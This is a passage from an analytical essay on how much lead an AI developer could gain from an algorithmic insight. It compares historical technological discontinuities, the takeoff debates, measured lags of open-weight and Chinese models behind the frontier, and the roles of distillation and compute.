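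An error in G matters far more here than in the forward calculation, because the formula raises G to the power T. If software progress is 10× a year rather than 3×, the lead from a tenfold insight shrinks by only about three months, but the insight needed for a three-year lead grows from 3,400× to 125,000×. If a compute slowdown also slowed software progress, and G fell to 4.7×, a three-year lead would take only about 100×, and the Transformer's 352× would give a 3.8-year lead. Automated AI research could instead raise the requirement. If a rival improved at the pace that Redwood Research guesses for full automation, even a one-year lead would take a millionfold insight.

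A developer with R times its rival's training compute needs an insight of only G^T / R. With ten times the compute, a 340× insight is enough to outrun three years of progress in the middle case. A Transformer-sized insight at the company with the largest data centers would just about be enough, if nobody else learned the method.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Nobody has measured a single AI insight that multiplied efficiency by thousands, but other technologies have made large jumps. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) collects these jumps and measures each by how many years ahead of the previous trend it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

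If the trend is exponential, this is the same calculation as ln k / g, where k is the ratio of the new value to the one the trend predicted. Explosives show how it works. Engineers rate an explosive by how much TNT would do the same job, which is very close to the definition of an efficiency multiplier. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, this rating went from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The jump was 2,250×, and ordinary growth was a factor of four per thousand years, so the rule gives

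1,000 · ln 2,250 / ln 4 ≈ 5,600 years

AI Impacts, working from the detailed data, gets about 7,000.

In the middle case, an AI insight of 2,250× would be worth 34 months. The difference comes entirely from the background rate, and the same is true of other famous jumps:

| Event | What improved | Size of the jump | Years of earlier progress | Same multiplier at G = 15×, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
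| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 2,250× | about 7,000 | 34.2 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 35× | about 500 | 15.8 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Weight of the largest ship | about 5× | about 400 | 7.1 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 4× | 351 | 6.1 |

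The last column only compares sizes, since speed and weight are not efficiency multipliers. Still, most of these jumps equaled centuries of progress because the earlier trends were so slow. The choice of trend also affects the result. The *Great Eastern*'s lead falls from 400 years to 11 or 13 if we account for the fact that warship size had been growing faster than exponentially.

Chess is the nearest thing to an AI example. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress in the best program's rating. A later study, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years, in a trend that was otherwise very regular from 1984 to 2018. Part of the jump came from hardware. The Swedish association that compiled the ratings introduced faster computers at the same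 time as a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Other rating lists, which hadn't changed their hardware, showed a smaller but still large jump. Only the engine's share would count as an insight, because a rival could buy the same computer. For general AI in the middle case, a four-year jump would require an efficiency multiplier of about 51,000×.

A large jump ahead of a trend also doesn't imply a large lead over competitors. Planes got faster for 16 years before one could cross the Atlantic nonstop. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, so with enough range it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. Once planes could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, all the progress in speed showed up in the trend at once. But everyone who built planes had shared in that progress, and several crews were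 preparing to fly for the same newspaper prize. Alcock and Brown won it with a flight 351 years ahead of the trend, though their lead over the other crews was far smaller.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equivalent to at least ten years of progress, 39 of which were equivalent to at least a hundred years. In many cases, the trend before the jump was too short or too noisy for the jump to mean much. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. These occurred in about a third of the trends, at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, and accounted for 14% of all progress.

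These frequencies are closer to an upper bound than an average, because the researchers picked trends they suspected of containing jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found 12 with big jumps. It assumes that a closer look would confirm a third of these as large and clear, or four out of 50, and adds that even this is probably too many. The data behind the list of ten events are also patchy. Grace expects many small errors, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three events.

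The bigger problem for AI leads is the size of the jumps AI Impacts counted. A ten-year jump in AI would need a multiplier of almost 600 billion in the middle case, and AI Impacts did not systematically count the jumps of two to five years that would matter to a competitor. We therefore can't use its historical cases to estimate the probability of an insight worth three years of progress. The cases do show that multipliers in the thousands are possible, but rare even among inventions that changed the world.

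### Whether a future insight could be much larger

History offers some support for Christiano's view that competing companies find the easy improvements early. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for everything else. Features that are not the main point of an activity jumped more often than its overall performance. AI companies compete on general capability, so it should be one of the smoother trends, though Grace leaves open whether direct effort makes jumps rarer.

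Yudkowsky agrees that every breakthrough has precursors but doesn't think they need to be impressive. One of his examples in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, is the first nuclear reactor. An almost critical pile existed about an hour earlier, but it produced hardly any power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. A precursor with 95% of the technology may therefore have much less than 10% of the impact.

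Much of this argument is about what a given capability can do in the world, and it doesn't require a large k. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates it with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its growth from 5 to 15 produces a minor research paper, while growth from 66 to 200, at the same rate, transforms society. If AI has thresholds like that, change could be sudden even if every number in the first table is correct, and a lead of a few months could be decisive for whoever crosses one first.

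The argument about chimpanzees and humans has more bearing on k. A fairly small genetic change turned an animal with very limited technology into one that builds nuclear reactors. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or engineering, so it could easily leave a huge improvement in those skills unused, whereas companies optimise for usefulness directly. Yudkowsky answers that evolution wasn't selecting early humans for reactors either, yet the same small change worked across many fields at once, so improvements of that kind must exist. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it gives no reason to expect AI companies to miss all the smaller improvements on the way. Alexander came to agree with Christiano that the comparison shouldn't carry much weight.

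The most specific argument that a huge insight remains to be found is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and cites the human brain as evidence that this core exists. The brain's design has to fit into a small genome, and the cortex, which Byrnes regards as essentially one learning algorithm, consists of about 100 million similar units. People also learn from far less data than language models do. Children who are never exposed to a grammatical language will invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained only on ungrammatical text would not start producing grammatical text.

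Byrnes guesses that AI of this kind could reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute that language models took in 2022. Frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year, or 625× in four years, so that would be about 1/625,000 of the compute used in today's largest runs. Byrnes expects such an AI to far surpass today's best models, but even if it only equalled them, k would be at least 625,000, equivalent to 4.9 years of progress in the middle case.

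A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* gives a less extreme figure, estimating the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A method that needed only this much to match today's largest training runs, which use over 10²⁶ FLOP, would have a multiplier of more than 300, worth at least 25 months. Both calculations depend on guesses about how much computation the brain does, but they show why some people who compare AI with the brain expect insights far outside the measured range.

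One objection is that somebody should have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after they became possible, and offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. AI Impacts adds that people have invented many simple things, mostly without large jumps, so even if intelligence is simple, that wouldn't be enough to predict a large jump. The brain shows that a better algorithm is possible, but people have studied brains for decades and haven't been able to copy one.

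If a developer does find the new kind of AI, Byrnes thinks it would take 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. In this view, researchers working on a particular approach quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* finds some support for this in how little language models have gained from better learning algorithms since the Transformer. The new AI would also need little compute and no large collection of training data, so researchers could run experiments much faster. Byrnes argues that a slow takeoff requires some bottleneck that takes years to remove, and can't think of one.

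Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on tenfold increases in effective compute, can imagine a more gradual path. Greenblatt expects a poor version of a new method to come before a good one, and developers to reach new capabilities with a lot of compute before they reach them with less. The new approach might also build on language models instead of starting from nothing. The Transformer fits this picture fairly well, since much of its advantage came only with larger training runs, and by then every competitor could use it.

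Greenblatt is also unusual in giving probabilities for an insight of a stated size. The event is a sudden shift or burst of algorithmic progress worth at least two years of overall AI progress, or perhaps 400× in effective compute. Greenblatt puts it at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extremely capable superintelligence. In the three reference cases, 400× converts to 3.0, 2.2 and 1.5 years. Anyone who accepts the 10% should give a lower probability to a three-year insight in the middle case, since that needs 3,400×, and a lower one again to a single developer keeping it to itself. For the extreme scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, Greenblatt's figure is about 3%. These are one forecaster's rough judgements, and Greenblatt describes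 the 3% as not very stable. (Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff is a different quantity, because AI that improves itself could cause one without any single large insight.)

An insight as large as the one Byrnes describes might not give a long lead. If training takes a couple of weeks on one gaming graphics card, a rival that learns the method doesn't need a data center or a three-month training run. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be capable of training such an AI once the method is known. Despite the enormous multiplier, the copying lag could be very short unless the discoverer kept the secret well or used its few weeks of advantage to stop the others.

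### When no amount of compute is enough

If the old method's performance levels off and the new method exceeds that level, no amount of training compute will let the old method catch up, so k and ln k / g are undefined.

The multiplier also becomes unreliable well before that point. Suppose the old method's prediction error falls towards a floor of 2.0 as training compute C increases:

error = 2.0 + (C / C₀)^(−0.1)

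where C₀ is a constant. To match a new model with an error of 2.1, the old method needs a C of 10¹⁰ · C₀. To match an error of 2.01 it needs 10²⁰ · C₀, ten billion times more, and it can never match 2.0. A slightly better new model has raised the multiplier by a factor of up to ten billion. Very large values of k therefore deserve some suspicion, because they may mostly reflect how close the old method is to its ceiling.

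The cost of compute limits how large a multiplier a rival could match by scaling up the old method. If the leader trains with 10²⁶ FLOP and k is 3,400, a rival using the old method needs 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP to match it. The reply to *Foom & Doom 1* gives a price of about $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At that price, the rival's training run would cost about $225 billion, or about $50 trillion for the five-year requirement of 760,000×.

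A rival in this position can still copy the new method or find another way past the ceiling. When k is undefined, the lead is the copying lag d, and the growth rate of effective compute no longer helps estimate it.

When k seems impossible to calculate, a broader measure of capability may help. AI Impacts points out that any measure that starts at zero will show an infinite jump. The number of Xootr scooters, for example, went from zero to one on the first day of production, but the first Xootr wasn't an infinite advance in transport. Similarly, a benchmark on which all the old models score zero can make an insight look infinitely large, while an index of many benchmarks would show a finite gain. AI Impacts thinks that any important achievement should also show up in some broader measure that people had already been improving.

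The same insight can be worth many years of progress or only a few, depending on the rate of progress used to convert it. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are an example. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest working temperature from around 30 to over 90 kelvin. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, so the jump was worth about 140 years at that rate. Afterwards the record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that rate a gain of 60 kelvin takes only about 11 years.

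Davidson makes the same point about AI, with a hypothetical new method in which doubling compute helps as much as a 1,000-fold increase does today. A seemingly modest 100× of algorithmic progress within the new method would equal about 20 orders of magnitude measured by the old one. At 15× growth a year, a rival still using the old method would need 17 years to make up that difference. A rival that had the new method but lacked the later 100× of improvements would need about 20 months, if effective compute measured by the new method also grew 15× a year.

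## How long rivals take to catch up: the record of released models

A rival that copies an insight can end even a very long lead within months. The best record of how quickly rivals catch up covers two overlapping groups, developers of open-weight models and developers in China. Most estimates put them three to eight months behind the frontier. Nearly all of these estimates are backward-looking gaps, meaning the age of the leading model when a follower matches it.

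### The measured gaps

Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the frontier on the ECI in October 2025 and repeated the comparison for January to May 2026. It has separately compared Chinese models with American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards body NIST, runs its own tests. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

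Kimi K3 attracted the most estimates. scaling01 calculated one gap from ECI scores and another from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The newsletter Interconnects and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the gap more informally. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) gives the newest figures, measured on 3 December, for how far two open-weight models were behind earlier proprietary ones.

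| Follower | Period or date | Source | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
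| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Interconnects | 3 to 5 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | thezvi | about 6, at least 4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Raschka | 3.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Raschka | 5.8 |

The first row is an average over almost three years, so the rise from three months to four doesn't show that open-weight models lost ground in 2026. In cybersecurity, they seem to have gained some ground. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that recent open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 still performed significantly below the newest frontier models. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI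 ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, was warning that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag depends most on the choice of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that developers could not easily have trained on, found a gap of eight months. On GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

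GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it no more than two months behind. But CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

Even independent indexes can disagree, because they weight skills differently. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index when scaling01 used it, and Kimi K3 was particularly good at those. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis added harder reasoning problems, scientific research tasks and more unpublished tests. The change dropped Kimi from fourth place to twelfth, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an article by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) on why American models have pulled ahead again. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on the new version, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

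An 18-point deficit and Raschka's figure of 93 days could both be right. If the leaders' scores have just risen sharply, a follower can score far below them and still match the best model of three months ago.

The measured gap also depends on when it is measured, because developers release models only every few weeks or months. Between a follower's releases, its best score stays the same, so the backward-looking gap grows by one day every day, then drops when the next model comes out. A follower that is four months behind on each release day and releases a model every four months is six months behind on average. The estimates for Kimi K3 date from soon after its release, when the gap was smallest, while Epoch AI averages the gap over every day. The 14-month maximum for Chinese models came in May 2024, when one of them passed GPT-4.

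A forward-looking gap can be much longer than a backward-looking one. When scaling01 fitted trend lines to the ECI scores of American and Chinese frontier models, the backward-looking gap was 6.1 months. But the Chinese trend line does not reach the level of Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch.

All of these comparisons use released models, and the leaders may have better ones that they haven't released. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They put the delay between the end of Mythos's training and the public release of Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. If a follower released its models immediately, a delay of 114 days would hide 3.7 months of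 the leader's advantage. But followers also need time for testing, so the hidden advantage is only the difference between the two delays.

### An eight-point gap and a four-month lag

Epoch AI gives the 2026 gap in ECI points as well as in months, which allows a check. Open-weight models were 8 points below the frontier on average, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that distance takes

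8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9 months

and yet the lag was only four months. A wrong growth rate can't explain the difference. Between GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the frontier rose from 154.2 to 159.4 points, which is again about 14 points a year.

The explanation is Epoch AI's definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the ECI many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. A model that is probably worse therefore counts as having caught up, as long as the difference could be noise. If the best estimate of the open-weight model's ECI has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months. Rounding and the jumps between releases could easily account for the remaining month.

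Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 with 151.6 points. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November 2025, so by the strict definition Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If a difference of under two points counts as noise, the two models are level, and the lag is counted from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December, which shortens it to 4.3 months.

Six or seven months is the better figure for converting a gap into an efficiency multiplier, because the rule requires the most likely gap between two models. The four-month figure is closer to a lower bound.

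The October 2025 figure also looks too short. The three-month lag for open-weight models corresponded to about 7 ECI points, but the frontier rose by only about 10 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. At that pace, 7 points take more than eight months. This is close to the seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, using a simpler test that treats scores within one point as equal. If the three-month figure were right, the gap between it and the seven-month figure would be hard to explain, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

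### How reasoning training spread

The gap between two models combines the effects of many methods, but with reasoning training we can follow a single insight from one developer to the next. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Alibaba released a small reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, 2.5 months later, DeepSeek released R1 after 4.3 months, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet after 5.4. R1 scored higher than o1-preview on the ECI, although Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1.

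If reasoning training was worth about 10×, a rival relying on ordinary middle-case growth would have needed 10.2 months to catch up. In 4.3 months, its effective compute would have grown only 2.6×, so DeepSeek evidently caught up by adopting reasoning training itself.

These intervals only approximate how long copying took, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of the announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic worked out the method quickly and spent most of the 5.4 months training, testing and deciding when to release a product.

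Matching o1's quality took longer than producing a working reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues compared models on benchmarks that were popular when the models came out. R1 was 12.1 points below o1 on their combined score, and DeepSeek closed that gap with an update in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The lag for this one insight was 4.3 months if a working reasoning model is enough, or 8.5 months if the model has to match o1's quality.

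Cloutier and colleagues made the same comparison for two other periods. In the early period of scaling, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and open-weight models did not close that gap until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In the current period of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each period, which would imply about 17 months for the early period.

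Three periods are very little evidence for a trend, and six months is still well over half of 8.5. The benchmarks may also make followers look closer than they are. Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on the combined score, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. Followers are catching up in fewer months, but leaders now release more models in the meantime, because frontier releases have gone from one every 120 days in the reasoning period to one every 51 days in the agent period. Open-weight models took about two release intervals to match o1, but roughly three to four to match Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

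AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a useful comparison from outside language models. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team knew the general design but not the exact architecture or training techniques, which DeepMind published on the same day that the team published its own program, RoseTTAFold. The team used roughly half as much compute to train RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on one standard measure of accuracy, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

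Publishing a method doesn't necessarily make it spread faster. Researchers introduced Gated DeltaNet, a design that can replace part of the usual attention mechanism, in late 2024. According to the newsletter Interconnects, ideas of this kind were in frontier models by mid-2026. Interconnects considers that quick, but it is still about a year and a half, much longer than reasoning training took to spread. This is probably because o1's success was obvious, whereas developers had to find out for themselves whether the new architecture would still help in a very large model.

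### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Many followers have much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for a tenfold disadvantage: inventing better methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

Inventing better methods probably doesn't narrow the gap at all. Scarcity pushes developers to be efficient, and DeepSeek has found important improvements. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. It can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts junior salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

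Interconnects is more optimistic about Chinese developers, who have raised far less capital but have fewer users to serve, so they can devote a larger share of their compute to training. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3's architecture, data and training recipe together made it about 2.5× as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. This gain is impressive, but it is slightly less than a year of software progress in the middle case, which is about what a developer needs each year to keep pace.

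Replicating the leaders' methods helps more, but Epoch AI doubts that it can make up for having a tenth of the compute. The leaders also copy from the followers, and a follower still has to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the former name of Z.ai) use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to if they could copy finished recipes. Economists have found that when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Market value is a poor proxy for compute efficiency, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest a tenfold gain.

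Distillation is the most promising of the three, because a weaker developer gains more from a stronger model's outputs than a stronger developer gains from a weaker model's. Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold, but by less than the full factor of ten. The middle-case lag from a tenfold disadvantage falls from 10.2 months to 5.3 if distillation makes up a factor of three, and to 3.1 if it makes up a factor of five.

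The evidence for a gain of this size is patchy. After DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, those models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude less on a mathematics benchmark. The gap between these results is a reason not to rely on any single benchmark. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the gain from distillation.

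Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) to distill R1 into the smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its alleged use of Claude. But much smaller models lose some of the original's capability. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Developers also have to do their own reinforcement learning to get reasoning that works across many kinds of tasks. Leaders can also keep their best models private, which would leave followers with weaker ones to learn from.

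Comparing two models gives a rough idea of how much followers gain beyond ordinary software progress. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much. Kimi K2.5 came out 5.7 months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. After accounting for the difference in scores and 5.7 months of software progress, the unexplained compute gap is a factor of about five in the middle case and a little over two in the fast case. Distillation could explain this gap, but so could tuning to benchmarks or an error in the GPT-5 compute estimate, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

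Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. In the view of Interconnects, the contribution was relatively small at most, while thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled". In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that Chinese developers build with their own compute, talent and data from those they derive from the United States, for instance through distillation or smuggled chips. If the derived share is large, today's gap is a poor guide for forecasting how fast China would catch up if American developers slowed down.

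### Compute and "secret sauce"

Mertens and colleagues, whose regressions on 809 models are the most systematic attempt to separate compute from company secrets, find very large differences in efficiency. They fit

log-odds of the score = constant + β · log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

with β = 0.79. A developer effect of ν is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β). For Microsoft, ν is 1.41, so its models get as much from their compute as those of small developers would from 61 times more. For DeepSeek the factor is only 2.3.

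Under the rule, a multiplier of 61 would be an 18-month lead in the middle case, but Microsoft was nowhere near 18 months ahead of the field. The largest efficiency differences are among small models. These benefit most from distillation, which Mertens and colleagues count as part of a company's "secret sauce". Their separate regression for major developers' larger models implies that OpenAI is about three times as efficient as Microsoft, although the margin of error is wide. An efficiency advantage in small models evidently doesn't give a company a lead at the frontier.

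At the frontier, compute explains 80% to 90% of performance. Its share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5. Over the same period, shared progress raised efficiency 7.5-fold, while the training compute of the top model grew almost 5,000-fold.

That last number is probably too high. The study uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model that was itself compute-heavy. If GPT-4.5 used only a tenth of that compute, extra compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9 to the improvement between the two models on the log-odds scale, still the largest contribution by far. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these outside estimates, and compute remained the main source of frontier progress.

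Efficiency also varies widely within a single company. After accounting for the developer and the release period, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from specialisation, since a model tuned for one kind of test can look very efficient on it. Comparing one model from each of two companies may therefore reflect differences between those models more than differences in the companies' secrets.

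### Converting the lags into effective compute

A backward-looking gap of m months corresponds to a ratio of G^(m/12) between the leader's effective compute and the follower's:

| Gap | Slow (G = 7.5×) | Middle (G = 15×) | Fast (G = 50×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0× | 2.5× | 3.7× |
| 6 months | 2.7× | 3.9× | 7.1× |
| 7 months | 3.2× | 4.9× | 9.8× |
| 8 months | 3.8× | 6.1× | 13.6× |

In the fast case, probably the best fit since 2024, a tenfold advantage in training compute would produce almost exactly a seven-month gap if both sides had equally good methods. In the middle case, the same gap would mean that a follower with a tenth of the compute used it about twice as efficiently as the leader. Neither result leaves much room for a large secret multiplier at the leading companies. But they could still have one that the gap doesn't reflect, if followers make up for it through distillation.

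The ratio also doesn't determine the copying lag. Suppose the gap is four months in the middle case. If the leader has 2.5 times the follower's training compute, the follower could be copying every method instantly. If both have equal compute and all software progress comes from the leader's secret methods, the steady-state formula gives a copying lag of 9.9 months. If only half of it does, the lag is 19.7 months. A follower with good ideas of its own could have no gap at all and still take years to copy any particular method.

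The lags for individual methods are more direct evidence, but they come from a biased sample. We know how long reasoning training took to spread because OpenAI announced o1 and competitors released models that visibly worked the same way. If a company has kept a method secret for three years, nobody outside can date its first use, so the slowest cases are missing from the record.
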